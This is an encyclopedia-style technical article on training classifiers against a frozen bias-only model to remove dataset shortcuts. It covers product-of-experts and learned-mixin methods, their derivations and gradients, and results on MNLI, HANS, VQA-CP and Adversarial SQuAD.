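# Training a classifier against a frozen bias-only model: shortcut removal and the loss of valid strategies

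## Shortcuts in datasets and the tests that expose them

Training against a frozen bias-only model is a method for keeping a classifier from relying on shortcuts in its training data. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. A *shortcut*, which many papers call dataset bias, is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A *valid strategy* is a way of predicting the label that still works when the shortcut fails. During training, the method pairs the classifier with a second model that already predicts from the shortcuts, so the classifier gains little by learning them too. Researchers disagree about whether this also makes the classifier lose some valid strategies.

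*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy task to show why shortcuts are hard to notice. A small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on new pictures with the same layout cannot reveal which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answers. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

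Papers in this field therefore report two kinds of score. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data where the training shortcuts still hold. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data where someone has removed or reversed those shortcuts, and it is always relative to a particular shortcut. Moving the stars and moons breaks the location rule but leaves pixel counting intact, so a classifier that counts pixels would pass that test and fail one with randomised sizes.

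### Negation and word overlap in natural language inference

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference. The classifier is given two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* (the hypothesis is true if the premise is), *contradiction* (the hypothesis is false if the premise is true) or *neutral* (it might be either). The usual training set is MultiNLI, or MNLI, which *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced. Crowd workers were given a line of text and asked to write one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) reports 393,000 pairs, balanced across the three labels, so the chance level on MNLI is about 33%.

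People who have to write many such sentences quickly fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example from SNLI, an older dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way. Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding *not* is an easy way to make a sentence false, and across the dataset negation words such as *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* became strong signs of contradiction. Entailments containing any of those four words are rare: *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 in an MNLI training split of 206,175 examples, or 0.7%.

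To measure the extent of such habits, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not do the task as intended, but it still reached 53.9% on MNLI's *matched* test set, whose texts come from the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% on the *mismatched* set, whose genres do not appear in training. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35%. The shortcut worked almost as well on new genres because the same kind of crowd work produced both sets, so accuracy on the mismatched set, here and in later results, is still in-distribution accuracy in the sense above.

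The other well-known shortcut in MNLI is word overlap. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of "The judge was paid by the actor," which entails "The actor paid the judge." If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, the words are the same but the entailment disappears. The MNLI training set contains 2,158 examples that fit the overlap rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right 89% of the time on pairs of this kind. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can handle these with another crude rule, predicting contradiction when only the premise has a negation, so they don't force it to learn who did what to whom.

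### Typical answers in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image. The shortcut is the *question type*, meaning the first few words of the question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the original VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image or reading further gives 87% accuracy, because people mostly asked about things they could see. Goyal and colleagues then built VQA v2, in which most questions come with two similar images that call for different answers. This weakened the shortcut but did not remove it, and a model given only the question still scored 43% on the new version.

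### Four tests

**MNLI Hard** removes the examples that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues ran such a classifier over the test data, labelling the examples it got right *Easy* and the rest *Hard*. Of the three ordinary inference models they then tested, the best scored 77.0% on the full matched set, 87.6% on the Easy part and 64.1% on the Hard part.

The filter also creates a new clue that points the other way. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing *no* leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples. The premise-blind classifier scores 0% on the Hard set by construction, compared with 33% for random guessing. MNLI Hard therefore partly reverses the shortcut, so a model can lose points by following it or gain some by doing the opposite.

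Versions of the set differ as well. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, filtered MNLI with their own hypothesis-only classifier, which reached 54%, and kept 4,400 examples for testing. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, scored 75.6% on these examples with ordinary training, against 84.3% on the unfiltered mismatched set. This modest gap leaves limited room for any method to show an improvement.

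McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models rely on word overlap. They wrote sentence templates and generated 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs, so a model that predicts entailment whenever the words overlap gets the other half wrong. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences. A model trained on MNLI predicts one of three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took its highest-scoring label and counted contradiction and neutral as non-entailment.

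Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%, but several quite different behaviours produce that score. In the table below, the first three rows and the last column are calculated. The measured rows come from *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), which trained BERT and the much smaller TinyBERT on MNLI in the ordinary way.

| Predictor | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | All of HANS |
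|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three labels | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Always entailment | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never entailment | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 99.80% | 0.44% | 50.1% |
| BERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 98.12% | 26.74% | 62.4% |

TinyBERT follows the overlap rule almost exactly, and BERT follows it most of the time. A model that had learned a *reversed shortcut*, predicting against the rule, would score the same 50% overall as one that follows it, and so would a model that had learned nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires separate scores for the two halves of HANS. The test is also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so word overlap is unlikely to have caused their mistakes.

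**VQA-CP** ("changing priors") reverses the question-type shortcut. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pooled the training and validation questions of VQA and grouped them by question type and correct answer, so that all "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They then assigned each whole group to either the new training set or the new test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The researchers did not change the kind of image.

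A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. Agrawal and colleagues note that the second score should be zero and is higher only because human annotators disagreed. The strongest model they tried fell from 59.71% on VQA v2 to 36.33% on VQA-CP v2. VQA has far more than two or three possible answers, so it has no round chance level like 33% or 50%.

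Because the groups are strictly separated, the answers that were correct for a given question type in training are never correct for that type in the test, apart from annotator disagreement. A model could rule out all of those answers without looking at the image and lose almost no accuracy. A gain on VQA-CP is therefore weaker evidence of attention to images than it seems, unless some other measurement rules out this reversed shortcut.

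**Adversarial SQuAD** tests models by adding a misleading sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia paragraph. Models often find the answer by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended to each paragraph a sentence that looks like it answers the question but doesn't. They replaced key words of the question with antonyms or near neighbours, invented a false answer of the right type, combined the altered question and false answer into a statement, and had crowd workers fix the grammar. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", one added sentence says that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881.

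F1 gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares some words with the true one. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but the score for each question is the worst result from up to five distractors, so it also captures people's ordinary slips. With one distractor chosen at random, people still scored 89.2%. The right sentence still shares words with the question in this test, but now the distractor does too.

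Clark and colleagues acknowledge that each of the four tests targets only the shortcuts its builders had in mind, so others may remain in the test data. A model that has stopped using one of the remaining shortcuts will score lower as a result.

### Training with a frozen partner

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a *bias-only model*, which is meant to predict the label from shortcuts alone. For VQA-CP it receives the question type but no image, and for HANS it receives a few word-overlap measurements. They then *freeze* this model, so that it no longer changes, and train the *main model* in an ensemble with it. They combine the two models' predictions and adjust only the main model to make the combined prediction correct. Suppose "green" is nearly always the right answer to some type of question in the training data. The bias-only model already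 predicts "green", so the main model gains little by learning the same shortcut and more by learning to answer the questions that the bias-only model gets wrong. At test time the researchers use the main model alone.

This procedure removes the main model's reward for learning whatever the frozen model already predicts well, without checking whether the frozen model has learned a shortcut or something valid. Even a model given only the question type can learn that "How many" calls for a number, which Clark and colleagues (2020) observe one can tell without looking at the image. This pattern holds in the test data as much as in training, so by the definition above it belongs to a valid strategy. Gururangan and colleagues likewise warn that the Easy examples in MNLI include genuine inferences, for instance from "dog" to "animal". A stronger frozen model can learn more of these valid patterns,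 and when Clark and colleagues froze a stronger one in their 2020 experiments, the main model sometimes ended up close to random guessing.

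## How a classifier is trained against a frozen bias-only model

The simplest way to combine the main model with its frozen partner is to multiply their probabilities. For each training example, the main model outputs a probability for every label, a list written here as p, and the frozen model outputs its own list, b. Clark and colleagues compute the ensemble's probabilities, e, as

e = softmax(log p + log b)

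The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding logarithms and then taking the exponential multiplies the original numbers, so the ensemble's probability for a label is p × b for that label, divided by the sum of these products over all labels. Such a model is called a *product of experts*, and Clark and colleagues call their version *bias product*.

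Suppose a hypothesis contains the word "never". A frozen model that has learned the negation shortcut gives contradiction 80% and the other two labels 10% each. The main model, which also reads the premise, gives entailment 60% and the other two labels 20% each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.16 for contradiction, 0.06 for entailment and 0.02 for neutral. Dividing by their sum, 0.24, gives an ensemble prediction of 67% contradiction, 25% entailment and 8% neutral.

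The training loss is the ensemble's cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the ensemble gives the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the correct label is contradiction and 1.39 if it is entailment. Training then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It computes the gradient only for the main model's parameters and treats the frozen model's probabilities as constants.

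When the experts' probabilities are multiplied, any single expert can make an outcome arbitrarily unlikely by giving it a very low probability, as *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) points out. Clark and colleagues ran into this on VQA-CP, where the frozen model sometimes gave an answer a probability of exactly zero. The ensemble then couldn't choose that answer, whatever the main model's output, so they softened the frozen probabilities by adding a learned amount to them.

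### Where the method comes from

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed multiplying probability distributions for a different purpose. His experts modelled the data itself. Each gave a probability to a whole image or sentence, and the product was high only where every expert's probability was reasonably high. For sentences, one expert might enforce tense agreement and another number agreement. Normalising such a product requires summing over every possible image or sentence, which is rarely feasible, and much of the paper develops a way to avoid that sum. An MNLI classifier has only three labels to sum over, so it can normalise the product exactly.

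Hinton also kept all the experts and preferred to train them together. In his simulations, training them separately first made the product more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Researchers who train against a frozen model deliberately train the bias-only model first and discard it once the classifier is trained.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same objective at about the same time as Clark and colleagues. In their method, DRiFt, they train a biased classifier on limited input, such as the hypothesis alone, and fix its parameters. They then train a second classifier on the full input to fit what the first leaves unexplained, using the sum of the two classifiers' *logits* (the scores that go into the softmax) to predict the label. Logits differ from log probabilities only by an amount that is the same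 for every label, and the softmax cancels that amount. Adding logits is therefore equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as bias product does.

### The derivation from conditional independence

Clark and colleagues justify the product with a probability argument. Split the input x into the shortcut features, s, and the rest, r. Capital P stands for true probabilities in the training data, as opposed to a model's estimates. The argument assumes that s and r are *conditionally independent given the label*, meaning that among examples with the same label, s carries no information about r. For negation, this would mean that contradictions containing "never" are otherwise just like contradictions without it.

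1. Bayes' rule, applied with r held fixed, gives P(y | s, r) ∝ P(y | r) × P(s | y, r). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every label, and normalising removes it.
2. Conditional independence makes r irrelevant to s once y is fixed. The last factor becomes P(s | y), which leaves P(y | r) × P(s | y).
3. A second use of Bayes' rule gives P(s | y) = P(y | s) × P(s) / P(y).
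4. P(s) is the same for every label, so it drops out.

The result is

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | r) × P(y | s) / P(y)

The factor P(y | r) is the valid predictor, which uses everything except the shortcut. The frozen model is supposed to estimate P(y | s). Researchers usually can't train a classifier on r directly, which would be simpler, because they can't remove the shortcut from the input. For example, the words that overlap between a premise and a hypothesis also carry the meaning of the two sentences. The main model therefore receives the full input. Researchers train the product to match P(y | x), with P(y | s) already supplied, and hope that the main model will learn to compute P(y | r).

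The remaining term, P(y), is the *class prior*, the share of training examples with each label. Both P(y | r) and P(y | s) reflect how common a label is, so dividing by P(y) keeps the product from counting this twice. Clark and colleagues leave the term out, for reasons that vary by task. MNLI's labels are equally common, so the division would change nothing. In reading comprehension, the model chooses positions in a passage, and the frozen model cannot easily learn a general preference among positions. In visual question answering, they want the main model to lose its preference for common answers.

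### The gradient on each example

The effect of the frozen model on training is easiest to see in the gradient. Write m(k) for the main model's logit for label k, and w(k) for the frozen model's. If the correct label is y, the loss is

L = −[m(y) + w(y)] + log Σ exp(m(j) + w(j))

where the sum runs over all labels j. The derivative of the bracketed part with respect to m(k), with its minus sign, is −1 when k is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the logarithm is exp(m(k) + w(k)) divided by the sum, which is the ensemble's probability e(k). Together they give

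∂L/∂m(k) = e(k) − 1 for the correct label, and e(k) for every other label.

This is the ensemble's probability e(k) minus the *one-hot* label, a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the main model's probability p(k) in place of e(k). Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson give an equivalent formula in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), but they train the bias-only model alongside the main model instead of freezing it.

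In the "never" example, if the correct label is contradiction, the gradient on its logit is −0.33, compared with −0.80 in ordinary training. If the correct label is entailment, the gradient is −0.75 instead of −0.40. The frozen model reduces the gradient's magnitude on examples where the shortcut works and increases it where the shortcut fails.

The gradient is never positive for the correct label's logit and never negative for the others. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so an example's own gradient raises the logit of its correct label and lowers the others, whatever the frozen model predicts. An example on which a strategy works therefore never directly penalises that strategy. If the method pushes the main model away from a strategy, the push has to come from other examples, on which the strategy gives the wrong answer and which now count for more.

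He et al. explain the same gradient by rewriting the objective as ordinary training plus an extra term, −log Σ b(k)p(k), which rewards the main model for putting little probability where the frozen model puts a lot. Alone, this term pushes the main model away from the frozen model's prediction, even when that prediction is correct. But when the frozen model gives the correct label a probability of 100%, the push exactly cancels the ordinary gradient. When the frozen model spreads its probability evenly, the extra term has no gradient, so training is ordinary.

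With two labels, each model needs only one logit. If the correct label is the positive one, the gradient is σ(m + w) − 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the two-label version of the softmax. The table below gives the calculated size of the gradient for three frozen logits. A main logit of 0 means the main model is undecided, and a main logit of 5 means it gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%.

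| Frozen model | Frozen logit | Frozen probability of the correct label | Gradient size at main logit 0 | Gradient size at main logit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | +4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Certain and incorrect | −4 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The names of the three rows come from Sanh and colleagues, who analysed this binary case. When the frozen model is uncertain, the ensemble's prediction is the same as the main model's, and training is ordinary. When the frozen model is certain and correct, the main model receives almost no gradient. When the frozen model is certain and incorrect, the main model keeps receiving a sizeable gradient even after it classifies the example correctly, because its logit has to outweigh the frozen model's. Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI contains examples of all three kinds. Without the certain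 and incorrect ones, no training example would discourage the shortcut.

The small gradients on examples where the frozen model is certain and correct also leave the main model's mistakes there largely uncorrected. If the frozen logit is +4 and the main logit is −2, the main model alone is wrong, but the ensemble still gives the correct label a probability of 88%. The gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.88 in ordinary training. Sanh and colleagues also tried adding the ordinary cross-entropy to the ensemble loss, which restores part of the gradient on such examples.

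The method ignores an example completely only when the frozen model gives the correct label a probability of 100%, though descriptions often state that it ignores examples the frozen model classifies correctly. If that probability is 80%, an undecided main model still receives a gradient of 0.20. He and colleagues found that their models learned slowly, so they trained BERT for eight passes through the data instead of four, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

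### What the main model converges to

With enough data and a flexible enough main model, cross-entropy training brings the ensemble's prediction to P(y | x), the true label probabilities in the training data. Since the ensemble's prediction is proportional to p × b, the main model's own output must then satisfy

p(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y | x)

Xiong, Chen and colleagues state this optimum for bias product, DRiFt and one reweighting method in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021). Suppose that among training pairs like the one with "never", 67% are contradictions, 25% entailments and 8% neutral. An ordinary classifier would learn these proportions and answer "contradiction". Dividing them by the frozen model's probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, then normalising, gives about 20% contradiction, 60% entailment and 20% neutral, so a main model at the optimum answers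 "entailment".

Whether this quotient is the valid predictor depends on the earlier derivation. Substituting its result for P(y | x) gives

p(y | x) ∝ P(y | r) × [P(y | s) / b(y | x)] / P(y)

The main model's output therefore equals P(y | r) if three conditions hold. The shortcut features and the remaining features must be conditionally independent given the label. The frozen model's output must match P(y | s), so that the bracket cancels. All labels must also be equally common, so that P(y) cancels. Xiong and colleagues do not state the third condition when they first give the result, but their later theorems assume balanced labels. The second condition fails if the frozen model is overconfident or also predicts from valid features. Later sections cover both cases.

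Breaking the third can change the answer even when the frozen model has learned no shortcut. Suppose that 75% of the training examples have label A and 25% have label B, and that the frozen model's features are uninformative, so it always outputs 75% A and 25% B. For an input whose true probabilities are 60% A and 40% B, the quotient is 33% A and 67% B. The main model learns to answer as if the labels were balanced, which helps if they are balanced in the test data and hurts if they are still 75 to 25.

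The frozen model that Clark and colleagues built for HANS distinguishes only entailment from non-entailment. They gave the two groups equal total weight in training so that the model would not learn a class prior. It splits its non-entailment probability evenly between neutral and contradiction, so when its features are uninformative, it outputs 50% entailment, 25% neutral and 25% contradiction, although each label makes up a third of MNLI. Dividing by these probabilities doubles neutral and contradiction relative to entailment. Part of any shift towards non-entailment on HANS could therefore come from this mismatch rather than from removing the word-overlap shortcut.

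Researchers can also multiply in several frozen models at once, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do with bias-only models that capture different shortcuts. At the optimum, the main model's output is P(y | x) divided by each frozen model's probability. If two of the frozen models have learned the same shortcut, the division removes it twice, and the main model predicts against it.

### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

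Conditional independence often fails, and Clark and colleagues tested the effect of this on a synthetic version of MNLI. They added a token to the start of every hypothesis and another to the end. In 80% of the training examples, the last token was "0" and the first token matched the correct label nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, the last token was "1" and the first token was random. The last token therefore indicated whether the first was reliable, but only the main model received it, because the frozen model's input was limited to the first token.

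The formula for the optimum implies that the main model will learn a reversed shortcut here, treating the first token as evidence against the label it indicates. The token matches the label in about 79% of all training examples, so the frozen model gives the indicated label about 79% even on examples where the token is random. The main model then has to cancel that unjustified prediction. If it had no other evidence about the label, the optimum would be to give the indicated label only 6%, where an unbiased model would give it 33%. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5% for bias product on these examples. The model had learned a reversed shortcut, but a weaker one than in the extreme case, as expected when it also has evidence from the sentences. It scored 71.85% on test data with random first tokens, against 63.23% for ordinary training and 78.86% for a model trained with random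 tokens.

Their remedy, *learned-mixin*, lets the ensemble decide for each example how much the frozen model should count:

e = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

To compute the weight g(x), the method multiplies the main model's last hidden layer by a learned vector and applies softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)) to the result. Softplus is always positive, so the ensemble cannot reverse the frozen model's prediction. The formula reduces to bias product when g = 1 and to ordinary training when g = 0, because the frozen model then has no influence.

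On the synthetic data, g averaged 0.00 where the first token was random and 1.91 elsewhere. The main model gave the indicated label 34.5% on the random examples, close to the unbiased 33%, and test accuracy rose to 75.75%. On VQA-CP, g also tended to be higher where the frozen model was more accurate. The frozen model's top answer to "How many" questions is "2", and g was 5.61 for the training question "How many animals?", whose answer was 2, but 0.17 for "How many birds?", whose answer was 17. On the test data, the rank correlation between g and the frozen model's expected accuracy was 0.77.

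Giving the ensemble this freedom creates a new problem, which follows from the optimum. With a weight g, the ensemble matches the training data whenever

p(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y | x)^g

For any value of g, some main model satisfies this condition, and all of these solutions have equally low loss. One solution is g = 0 with p equal to P(y | x), which is an ordinary classifier that still uses the shortcut. Xiong and colleagues therefore exclude learned-mixin from their statement of the optimum.

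Clark and colleagues found that training sometimes ended up near this solution. On the main version of Adversarial SQuAD, g averaged 0.13, and the main model's F1 was 42.25%, slightly below the 42.54% from ordinary training. The frozen model in this experiment scored each sentence by how many distinctive words it shared with the question, excluding pronouns and numbers. In another experiment, they removed all questions about places from the training set of a trivia dataset, and g averaged 0.25.

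To keep g away from zero, they added a penalty to the loss:

R = λ × H(softmax(g(x) × log b))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and H is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when it is spread evenly. The frozen model's probabilities are fixed, so only raising g can lower this entropy. For a frozen output of 50%, 25% and 25%, the entropy is 1.10 at g = 0, 1.04 at g = 1 and 0.26 at g = 5. With the penalty, the average weight rose from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on the trivia questions. F1 on Adversarial SQuAD rose to 51.84%.

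Weights this large also sharpen the frozen model's output. At g = 5, probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% act like 94%, 3% and 3%, and these sharper figures are the ones divided out at the optimum. Clark and colleagues attribute the high weights to the weakness of the frozen model, which gives every word in a sentence the same score and so leaves room for scaling up. That is plausible where the frozen probabilities are underconfident. But the penalty also encourages high weights where the probabilities are already accurate, and there a weight of 5 would overshoot and teach the main model a reversed shortcut.

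The best penalty strength also varied widely, from 0.005 on some of the synthetic data to 0.36 on VQA-CP and 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD. Clark and colleagues had no separate data with a similar shift for tuning it, so they tuned it on the test sets, which they call an important caveat. Scores for learned-mixin with the penalty are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, while bias product and plain learned-mixin have no such setting to tune.

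### Reweighting examples instead

A simpler method keeps the main model's loss function but gives less weight to examples that the frozen model gets right. As a baseline, Clark and colleagues multiply the loss on each example by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the frozen model's probability for the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise this factor to a power γ, which they set to 2. If the frozen model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the example's weight is then 0.04 instead of 0.20.

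Reweighting by 1 − b is easy to confuse with the product of experts because the two start out alike. In the binary case, when the main model is undecided, the product's gradient is exactly 1 − b and reweighting's is half of that. They diverge as the main model learns. Both methods change how much an example counts, but the product also changes how confident the main model has to become before the example's gradient becomes small. For example, when the main model's logit is 5 and the frozen logit is −4, the gradient is 0.27 with the product and 0.007 with reweighting.

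In another synthetic test by Clark and colleagues, the token at the start of the hypothesis matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it almost always ruled out one of the three labels. A frozen model that has learned this gives about 48.5% to each of the other two. The weights are then about 0.5 for 97% of the training examples, so reweighting has little effect. With random tokens at test time, the main model scored 70.36% after reweighting, compared with 68.06% after ordinary training and 77.33% with bias product. The optimum for reweighting is p(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × (1 − b(y | x)). With no other evidence, a main model at this optimum would give the token's label 5.5%, close to the 3% it would learn in ordinary training and far from the unbiased 33%.

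Xiong and colleagues show that weighting each example by 1/b has the same optimum as the product of experts, although training reaches it differently. If the frozen model gives the correct label a probability of 98%, the example keeps a weight of about 1, and the main model still learns from it in full. If the probability is 1.8%, the weight is about 56, so a few such examples can dominate training.

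Methods in this literature are not always named accurately. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses "product of experts" for a reweighting scheme that does not multiply probabilities together. Each example's weight is 1 divided by the sum of a small constant and the bias-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5. Confidence here means the highest probability the bias-only model gives to any label, whether or not that label is correct. The scheme therefore gives confident mistakes as little weight as confident successes, although confident mistakes contribute most to training in a real product of experts. Mathew's results thus have little bearing on the product of experts.

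## The case for freezing a narrow or weak bias-only model

The method has worked best when the frozen model could learn little besides shortcuts. Some researchers build the model by hand so that it receives only the shortcut features. Others give it the full input but keep it weak by making it very small or training it on very little data. Most of the scores below are from 2019 and 2020 and are for older models such as BERT. They are evidence about the training method, but little evidence of how current classifiers would do on these tests.

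### Hand-built bias-only models

In 2019, Clark and colleagues gave each frozen model only features they expected to fail on the test set. For VQA-CP, the model received only the question's type, which was one of 65. For HANS, it was a linear classifier with five inputs: whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, and two measures of how similar the two sentences' words are in meaning. For the trivia dataset with no place questions in its training set, the model received only tags marking the names of people, places and organisations in the passage.

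The table gives their results in percent, using F1 for SQuAD, exact match for trivia and accuracy elsewhere. Clark and colleagues report no in-distribution score for VQA-CP.

| Test | Ordinary training | Bias product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.18 | 39.93 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| HANS (BERT) | 62.40 | 67.92 | 64.00 | 66.15 |
| MNLI, in-distribution (BERT) | 84.24 | 82.97 | 84.29 | 83.97 |
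| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 | 47.17 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
| SQuAD, in-distribution | 80.61 | 78.63 | 80.39 | 75.94 |
| Trivia, place questions | 41.23 | 44.42 | 41.15 | 47.77 |
| Trivia, in-distribution | 59.27 | 60.02 | 61.64 | 57.74 |

Sanh and colleagues misquote one of these figures, listing bias product at 57.64% on Adversarial SQuAD instead of 47.17%. This error makes a gain of 4.6 points look like 15.

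On every test, at least one version of the ensemble beat ordinary training, but not always the same one. On VQA-CP, bias product added less than a point and learned-mixin added 9.5. On HANS, bias product added 5.5 points and learned-mixin 1.6, while simple reweighting did better than either, at 69.19%. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs on HANS and suspect that the ensembles made this instability worse.

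The gains usually came with lower scores on in-distribution data. Bias product lost 1.3 points on MNLI and 2.0 on SQuAD. With the entropy penalty, learned-mixin gained 9.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD. Some loss is expected even if the method works perfectly, because the shortcut gives right answers on in-distribution data and a model that drops it loses them.

The 5.5-point gain on HANS is the net result of a large loss on one half of the test and a larger gain on the other. BERT's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.7% on the entailed half and rose from 26.4% to 71.2% on the non-entailed half. The effect also differed among HANS's three groups of sentence pairs. In the lexical-overlap group, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, as in the example of the judge and the actor. In the subsequence group, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the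 premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". In the constituent group, the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". The averages in this table are calculated from the scores Clark and colleagues give for each half.

| HANS group | Ordinary: entailed | Ordinary: non-entailed | Ordinary: average | Bias product: entailed | Bias product: non-entailed | Bias product: average |
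|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96.30 | 49.03 | 72.7 | 53.67 | 81.34 | 67.5 |
| Subsequence | 99.58 | 7.88 | 53.7 | 69.47 | 62.93 | 66.2 |
| Constituent | 99.30 | 22.30 | 60.8 | 70.88 | 69.23 | 70.1 |

The whole gain comes from the subsequence and constituent groups, where ordinary BERT labeled nearly every pair as entailment. If the main model had answered "non-entailment" more often without telling the pairs apart any better, its average there would have stayed near 50%, so an average of 66% or 70% means that it does tell many of them apart. In the lexical-overlap group, ordinary BERT was already fairly good, and bias product lowered performance because the main model rejected almost half of the true entailments. The frozen model's uneven split between entailment and the other two labels, described earlier, may partly explain this.

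### The frozen hand-built model as an upper bound

Clark and colleagues used the method again in 2020, as a baseline for a technique that trains both models together. They called this baseline "Pretrained Bias" and treated its score as an approximate upper bound, because its frozen model was built by hand for the exact shortcut that the test targets.

Three of their datasets add an artificial shortcut to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. In Background, the colour behind the digit indicates the label. In Patch, the colour of the top-left square in a five-by-five grid indicates the label, and the other squares have random colours. In Split, a pair of colours in separate stripes indicates the label. The shortcut is right 90% of the time in training and random in the shifted test. The frozen model received only the identity of the modification, and they trained the main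 model with bias product. For VQA-CP and MNLI Hard, they used learned-mixin with the entropy penalty. The main model was BERT for MNLI and, for VQA-CP, LXMERT, which was pretrained on images and captions.

| Dataset | Shifted test: ordinary | Shifted test: Pretrained Bias | In-distribution: ordinary | In-distribution: Pretrained Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Background | 67.76 | 84.59 | 95.46 | 91.17 |
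| MNIST Patch | 58.53 | 72.96 | 90.34 | 79.72 |
| MNIST Split | 88.77 | 91.27 | 94.72 | 91.61 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.65 | 70.32 | 76.95 | 70.78 |
| MNLI Hard | 75.62 | 79.78 | 84.28 | 76.90 |

On the digits, a classifier that ignored the modification would score the same on both tests. The difference between the two scores shrank from 28 points to 7 on Background and from 6 to less than 1 on Split. The bound is only approximate, because the jointly trained alternative scored over a point higher than Pretrained Bias on both Patch and Split.

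A model could score well on VQA-CP just by ruling out the usual training answers, but it would then fail badly on held-out questions from the training distribution, where those answers are right. The Pretrained Bias model in the VQA-CP row scored 70.78% on 40,000 such questions, so it cannot have been ruling out the usual answers entirely. It might still underrate them slightly, which would account for some of the 6 points it lost. The 2019 VQA-CP results lack an in-distribution score, so they can't be checked this way.

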